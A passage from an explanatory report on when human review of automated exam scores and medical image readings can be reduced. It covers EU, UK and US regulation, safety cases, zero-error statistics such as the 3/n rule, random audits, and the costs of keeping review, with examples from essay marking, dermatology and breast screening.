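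The experienced doctors are the better comparison with the Polish study. Their confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so a moderate loss is still possible. But a loss as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely, at least among these six doctors and with this measure of success.

The evidence that AI assistance erodes skill is only suggestive. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even report that training with AI improved trainees' later work, though their study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists. The evidence also concerns people who work alongside software, whereas routing would take most cases away from people and leave them less practice.

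In England, many examiners are teachers who mark in the exam season, so that loss of practice could affect teaching. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a 2026 working paper for the exam regulator Ofqual, Williamson warns that replacing examiners with AI could reduce assessment expertise throughout the education system. It would also leave fewer people able to take over if the software failed when results were due. Nobody seems to have measured this risk.

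### The European Union's AI Act

Laws on human oversight mostly specify who must be able to act, and set few standards for how well they must do it. The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these include software that evaluates learning outcomes or decides admissions. An engine that scores a state exam would almost certainly count. A tool that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern generally would not, according to the Act's preamble. Medical software counts if it is a device that an outside body must assess before sale, which covers most diagnostic software.

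Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

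None of this requires a human to examine every case. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 normally requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers wrote no similar rule for exam scores or scans. A system like the Texas one, which people monitor and can override, could probably comply while releasing most of its scores without human review, although no court has ruled on this.

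These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it moved the start date for uses such as exam scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Freshfields, which stresses that the obligations themselves have not changed. Software already on the market may be exempt for longer, because the Act generally covers older systems only once their design changes significantly.

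### Decisions made solely by machine

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies and is stricter in one respect. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An exam result that decides whether a student graduates probably has such effects, but a score on a practice essay does not.

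An organisation may still automate a significant decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. These exceptions are narrower for health data, and a hospital that had no human read its mammograms would probably need each woman's explicit consent or a specific law.

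A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a person has signed it. European data protection authorities say that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a teacher who approves nearly every mark an engine suggests might not count as having decided the marks. A random audit would not take the cases released without review outside Article 22, because nobody has looked at them.

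The United Kingdom loosened its own version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act lets organisations automate a wider range of significant decisions that don't involve sensitive data such as health records, but people keep the right to human intervention.

### The US regulator

The FDA has no general rule that a clinician must check a medical device's output. It authorises each device for a stated use, which the maker must support with evidence. If the stated use is to help a physician read an image, a clinic that removes the physician goes beyond what the FDA has reviewed. If the device is meant to work without a physician, like the eye-screening software described earlier, the maker must show that it is safe and accurate when used that way.

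Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that only advises clinicians needs no FDA authorisation. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on it. Given the evidence on automation bias, the ability to review a recommendation is a weak protection. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

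Mammography has a stricter rule. Federal standards enforced by the FDA require a qualified physician to interpret mammograms, and the written report of every examination must name that physician. So even if the FDA authorised software to clear low-risk mammograms by itself, American clinics would probably still need a physician to read them until those standards changed.

### Marking exams in England

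England comes closest to requiring human judgement in every case. Ofqual (2024) states that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules, partly because they require human judgement in marking decisions. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* points out that the rules define an assessor as "a person". Ofqual also cites the risks of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. A machine can still mark a multiple-choice test, because Ofqual does not count computer marking as AI when human experts have fixed the marking scheme and the software can't adapt beyond it.

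Ofqual updated this policy in July 2026 but said its approach "remains the same", according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. In January, Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) had called AI promising for checking human marking and training new markers, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". It added that students must be able to challenge a mark, which is harder when nobody can reliably explain how the software arrived at it.

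The Texas system would therefore break the rules in England, since most of its answers get only a machine score. Arrangements with more human marking are harder to judge. Williamson writes that AI could not be the "sole or primary marker", which seems to rule out having an engine mark every script while people check only a few. But the paper also discusses designs in which people second-mark a subset or only monitor the statistics, and says that how much human involvement is sufficient "remains a key regulatory question".

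A dispute in November 2026 showed how much discretion the rule leaves. Guidance from the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents exam boards, allows teachers to use chatbots such as ChatGPT to help mark coursework. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's School in London, called the guidance preposterous, objecting that teachers had received no training and could use any chatbot they liked, according to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*. The council replied that AI must never be the sole or primary means of marking and that expert human oversight must remain.

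Both sides could be right about what the guidance permits. A teacher who marks an essay before comparing the result with a chatbot's has clearly made a human judgement. A teacher who reads the chatbot's mark first and finds it reasonable may also satisfy the rule, but has seen the software's answer before forming their own, like the radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion before they rated the mammogram.

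## The safety case for removing review

The EU's AI Act requires organisations to give someone the power to overrule high-risk software, but it sets no error rate at which a school or hospital could stop checking the results. Engineers usually justify a risky system with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British rail, nuclear and defence projects must have one, and so must many health IT systems in England's National Health Service (NHS). A hospital or exam board that wanted to stop reviewing some of its automated scores could also write a safety case.

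### Claim, argument, evidence and conditions of use

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this pump is safe for adult patients on a hospital ward". The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test and support with evidence. The conditions of use limit the case to certain users and settings. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026) quotes American guidance on infusion pumps, which recommends that makers state these conditions and write a separate safety case for each newly developed device.

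*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) gives an example safety case for Paige Prostate, software that marks suspected cancer on images of biopsy samples. Two of the seven authors worked for the company that makes it. The main claim is that a particular hospital has sufficient controls for the risks of using the software. The paper lists eight hazards, including a missed cancer and a late result, with the controls for each. The evidence for the smallest claims was still "to be developed" by the hospital's teams, so the paper shows the structure of a safety case more than it proves that the software is safe.

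For seven of the eight hazards, one of the controls is the instruction that a pathologist makes the final decision. Taking the pathologist away would remove that control and the training that teaches pathologists how the software fails. For four of the seven, the only control left would be testing the software. The eighth hazard, a late result, is rated "negligible" in severity only because pathologists can work without the software. A hospital therefore can't reuse a safety case for assisted reading after it removes the pathologist.

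The nearest equivalent in educational testing is the validity argument. Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposes that test makers list every inference between a student's answers and the use of the score, then check whether each is plausible. For a graduation essay, the chain might run like this: the engine gave a 4, trained raters would also give a 4, the student would write about as well on another question, and someone who writes that well should graduate. Replacing raters with software most directly affects the step from the engine's score to the raters' score. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) argue that this step needs more evidence when the scorer is a generative model than when it is an older engine built on measured features of the writing.

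### What the claim has to be

A safety case for removing review must show that, for a defined class of cases released without it, expected harm is no greater than under the present review. Expected harm is the probability of each kind of error multiplied by the harm it does, summed over all kinds of error.

The safety case for removing review compares the software with the people who do the work now, including their mistakes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists such comparative arguments as a separate type. They are fairer than demanding perfect software, but a lack of evidence that the software is worse is easily mistaken for a good result. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), the guidance on the mole-checking software DERM, cites a study in which DERM detected 94% of cancers and dermatologists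 working from images detected 97%. In another, DERM detected 96% and dermatologists who saw the patients detected 93.8%. The committee found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, but neither study tested for equivalence. In the first, the 95% confidence interval for DERM went as low as 84.7%, so the data could not rule out DERM missing 15% of cancers.

### Six premises

The claim depends on six premises:

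- The reference standard is sound.
- The rate of serious error among released cases is below a stated limit.
- It is below that limit in every relevant group.
- Conditions in use are like those in the tests.
- Somebody will notice deterioration in time.
- Wrong results can be corrected before they do most of their harm.

The safety case should start with the reference standard, because every error count depends on it. A sceptic would ask whether the people who supplied it could have made the same mistakes as the software, or were too few. NICE's committee had this worry about the second DERM study, in which a single dermatologist diagnosed every lesion that was not biopsied. A panel of readers from outside the group whose marks trained the engine would resolve this worry for essays, as would long follow-up of released patients through cancer registries in medicine.

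One objection to a limit on serious errors is that the developer can choose what counts as serious. Jia and colleagues warn that weighted kappa, the usual measure for prostate cancer grades, can mislead about safety because one confusion between neighbouring grades may be more dangerous than another. The hospital should therefore define a serious error before anyone sees the results, then count such errors in a random sample of the cases its rule would release without review.

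Some groups have too few cases to provide that evidence. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for less than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in the UK, according to NICE. DERM's maker reported no missed cancers among people with brown or black skin, but with so few cases this is weak reassurance. NICE's solution was to have a health professional continue reviewing these patients' results. This is sensible whenever the numbers are too small, but it means these patients keep waiting longer for a result.

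Conditions can differ between hospitals that use the same software. The three hospital trusts using Paige Prostate each connected it to their records differently. One removed patients' names before sending images out, which created a risk of returning a result to the wrong patient. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* treats a clinical pathway as a combination of technology, professionals and information, so testing the model alone is not enough. The evidence should come from the hospital's own system, which should include a check that withholds results when the machine, the software version or the type of patient is new.

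People now notice deterioration through review, so removing review makes it harder to notice. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* recommends matching the amount of monitoring to each device. A hospital can test its monitoring by inserting old cases with deliberately wrong results and measuring how many the auditors find, and how quickly.

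People rarely challenge a result they have no reason to doubt, which makes errors harder to correct. Patients whose moles DERM clears are told to seek help if the mole changes, and this will work for some of them. To judge how well it works, the hospital would need to know how many wrongly cleared patients came back and how long they took. The hospital should also rehearse its response to a technical fault and time how long it takes to find and re-read every image the faulty version released.

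### The 3/n rule

Suppose people check n released cases and find no serious error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

When a checked sample contains no errors, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate is about three divided by the sample size. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report no complications, for samples of more than 30. To show with 95% confidence that serious errors affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 released cases, a school needs about 3,000 checked cases with no serious errors.

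*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes a close parallel. A hospital short of beds with heart monitors puts 100 low-risk patients in ordinary beds, and none has a cardiac arrest. The true risk could still be as high as 3%. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) similarly note that after no events among n patients, three among the next n would be quite possible.

If the sample must contain no errors, good software will often fail the test. The table shows samples that would establish the same limit of 1 in 1,000 while allowing some errors. The last column gives the chance of passing for software whose true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit.

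| Serious errors allowed | Released cases to check | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% |
| 3 | 7,760 | 46% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 76% |

The school has to choose a row before it starts. If it checks 3,000 essays, finds one error and carries on to 4,750, it has had two chances to pass, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

These figures also assume that the checkers find every error. If they find only 80%, a clean sample must contain 3,750 cases. 3,000 essays from one exam session are good evidence about that session but much weaker evidence about next year's question.

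*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to using the upper bound to calculate expected harm. In the earlier clinic example, a $25 reading caught 80% of the cancers the software missed, and each missed cancer counted as a $100,000 loss. After 3,000 clean images, the upper bound of 1 in 1,000 implies that each reading avoids an expected loss of $80, so the clinic should keep reading. Treating all error rates as equally likely at the start gives an average estimate of about 1 in 3,000 and a benefit of $27, barely more than the reading costs. If good earlier studies suggest 1 in 20,000, the benefit is $4 and the readings are a waste of money.

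The paper recommends being candid about what is already known rather than deliberately cautious. That is good advice for weighing costs, but earlier studies may have used different X-ray machines or patients. It is therefore safer to base permission to release cases on the upper bound from the clinic's own sample.

### More groups and rarer diseases

Each group needs its own sample. If a school also wants to be 95% sure that the limit holds in all its groups at once, it needs more than 95% confidence in each, so the 3 in 3/n must be larger. *Rule of three (statistics)* gives 4.61 for 99% confidence and 5.3 for 99.5%.

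| Separate groups | Confidence needed in each | Clean cases per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 99% | 4,610 | 23,050 |
| 10 | 99.5% | 5,300 | 53,000 |

If a group makes up 2% of released cases, the school would have to check a simple random sample of 150,000 cases to get about 3,000 from that group, so it should sample the group separately.

When a disease is rare, most checked cases don't help measure how often the software would miss it. Suppose a screening programme wants to show that its software would release fewer than 5% of cancers. By the same rule, it needs to check about 60 women with cancer and find that the software would release none of their images. In the Norwegian mammograms, about 1 examination in 131 was followed by a cancer diagnosis, so finding 60 would take about 7,800 examinations. Finding 60 in a group that makes up 5% of women would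 take 157,000. If the limit were 1% of cancers, that group would require about 780,000 examinations, most of the million in the Norwegian study.

### Why a random audit has to continue

A school that sends only doubtful essays to human readers can't tell from the readers' daily scores how many errors are in the essays it releases without review. Suppose readers check the 2,000 least certain of 10,000 essays and find 200 serious errors. Their records would be the same whether the other 8,000 essays contained no serious errors or 80.

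Only a random sample of the released essays can distinguish between these possibilities. The school has to keep sampling after it stops reviewing the rest, because the error limit begins to matter then and the school would otherwise have no new evidence for it. The school should also choose the essays in a way that neither the engine's developers nor the students can predict.

American cervical screening has a similar rule for human readers. Before reporting results, laboratories must re-examine at least 10% of the smears that people have read as negative, so the audit also protects the patients whose smears are rechecked. New York's Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program (2016) proposed choosing these smears at random from the whole caseload and including patients at higher risk.

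A percentage is a poor way to set the size of an audit. A clinic that releases 2,000 results a year and audits 10% of them checks 200, so even finding no errors all year shows only that the error rate is below 1.5%. An exam board that releases 7 million answers could audit 1% and check 70,000. Small clinics would have to check a much larger share or combine their results with those of other clinics that use the same software in the same way.

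### Withdrawing review in stages

A hospital can collect most of this evidence before it takes any risk. In silent running, the software scores live cases but nobody acts on the results. This exposes technical faults and badly set cut-offs, as the NHS trial of Google's mammography software did within about two weeks.

In parallel scoring, the software and a reader judge each case separately, and the reader's decision stands until someone settles any disagreement. The hospital marks the cases that its rule would have released and counts the serious errors among them. Collecting the 3,000 cases takes the least extra work at this stage, because people are reading every case anyway. The hospital still needs a better reference than that one reader, at least for the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, since the software and the reader may have missed the same thing.

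Next, the hospital could release a tenth of the eligible cases without review, chosen at random, and keep reviewing the others. It could then compare what happens to the two groups, including effects that don't show up in a count of wrong scores, such as patients distrusting the result and going back to their doctor. NICE's lay members raised that concern about DERM.

Stopping rules should be set before release begins, because people who have already cut staff and announced savings will find it hard to reverse the decision to remove review. For example, an exam board with a limit of 1 serious error in 1,000 essays could pause release whenever a batch of 1,000 audited essays contains three or more serious errors.

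| True rate of serious error | Chance that one batch triggers a pause |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 200 | 88% |

The rule seldom interrupts good software and usually catches an error rate five times the limit within the first batch, but it would be slow to catch a rate just above the limit. Some events should cause a pause regardless of the error count, such as a new software version or a single error that suggests a fault affecting many cases.

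Cervical screening went through a version of these stages in the 1990s. Laboratories first used AutoPap, a machine that reads smears, to recheck slides that technicians had called negative. Its maker then asked the FDA to let it release some slides without human review. The FDA's advisers rejected the request in 1996, and the company later submitted prospective data on about 31,500 slides, according to Citeline's *In Brief*. The FDA approved the new use in 1998, after a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*. AutoPap could release up to a quarter of the slides it processed, but laboratories could not use it on slides they considered high-risk.

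The plan for DERM is looser. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* suggests that each hospital start with a second reading by a clinician and move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". It doesn't specify how many cases are needed to establish that confidence. NICE can withdraw its support if the company fails to collect evidence, but its guidance sets no number of missed cancers that would stop the release.

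### The cost of keeping review

Waiting for better evidence also harms people. More than 650,000 people in England were urgently referred for suspected skin cancer in 2023/24, and 120,000 of them waited longer than the 28-day standard to have cancer diagnosed or ruled out, according to NHS England. Only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer. People with painful conditions such as psoriasis wait behind these referrals. NICE cites a 2021 report that counted 659 consultant dermatologists in England and 159 full-time vacancies.

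NICE's figures allow a rough estimate of what a second reading of DERM's discharges achieves. Suppose DERM assesses 10,000 lesions, 600 of them cancerous. At 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity, it would discharge 30 cancers and 6,580 harmless lesions. Review raises sensitivity to about 98%, so it would find 18 of the 30 cancers. But in one study, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges. At that rate, they would keep roughly 2,600 to 3,300 people in the urgent queue, or about 150 to 180 for every extra cancer found.

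At the company's price of £17 each, the readings would cost about £6,200 per extra cancer found. The overturned discharges then take up specialist time and make people wait longer, which is a larger burden than the fees. These figures come from different studies, so the true ratio could be quite different, but a hospital that counted only reading fees would badly underestimate the burden of review.

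Even the financial case for removing review depends on where DERM is used. NIHR ARC KSS, a health research collaboration in south-east England, estimates that in hospital services the software returned £1.70 for every £1 spent and could return £2.00 without the second reading. In GP services, the estimated return would fall from £1.10 to £1.00.

NICE's committee first recommended only more research on DERM and later accepted its use while the evidence is collected. This is a reasonable compromise if the hospitals follow the patients they release. The committee was also unsure how much specialist time DERM would free, because many patients might simply move from the urgent queue to the ordinary one. If that happens, the argument from scarce staff is much weaker.

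### An essay, a graduation test and a cancer screen

A teacher might set an in-class practice essay that doesn't count toward a grade. *Automated Scoring of Constructed Response Items* points out that feedback helps most soon after the work, so a late score is nearly useless. The teacher knows the student and can correct an odd score the same day. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) supports asking for evidence in proportion to the risk, and a few hundred checked essays could be enough to justify skipping review.

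For the practice essay, the hardest premise to support is that the software is used under the conditions in which it was tested, because teachers write new questions every week and nobody has calibrated the software on them. This is tolerable as long as the scores are used only for practice. If the school starts using them to place students in classes, it needs a new safety case.

For a graduation test, the hardest premise to establish is the reference standard. Qualified readers often disagree by a point, so near the pass mark there is no agreed result against which to prove an error rate of 1 in 1,000. Scoring enough essays is feasible. Having nine readers score 3,000 released essays would take 27,000 readings, or $108,000 at the hypothetical price of $4 each used earlier, and the Texas random sample is already far larger than that.

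The exam board could limit unreviewed scoring to essays whose whole score interval lies above or below the pass mark. It could define a serious error as failing a student whom most of the nine readers would pass. Testing for this error would require 3,000 fails released without review, since the error can't occur among passes. The readers may still share a prejudice about how good writing sounds, so the board should also check whether the students who fail do badly on other evidence of their writing, such as coursework. It would have to correct any wrong fail before the student misses graduation or starts remedial classes.

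In breast screening, a later diagnosis is a better reference standard than any panel of readers can provide for essays, but it can take two years to arrive. The hardest premise to support is therefore that deterioration would be noticed. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year and leaves the 50,000 lowest-scoring mammograms unread, apart from a 10% random audit. In the Norwegian simulation, about 1 in 24,000 of these images contained a cancer that radiologists had found. If a fault raised that rate tenfold, to 1 in 2,400, the 5,000 audited images would contain about two such cancers in a year, with a 12% chance of containing none. The 45,000 unread images would contain about 19.

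A larger audit would find the fault sooner but save less reading. The programme could also watch for changes that can be detected without waiting for a diagnosis, such as a shift in the scores from one X-ray machine, and periodically run a fixed set of old mammograms with known cancers through the live system. These checks can catch a broken machine or a bad software update within days, but they would miss a change in the women or their tumours that left the scores looking normal.
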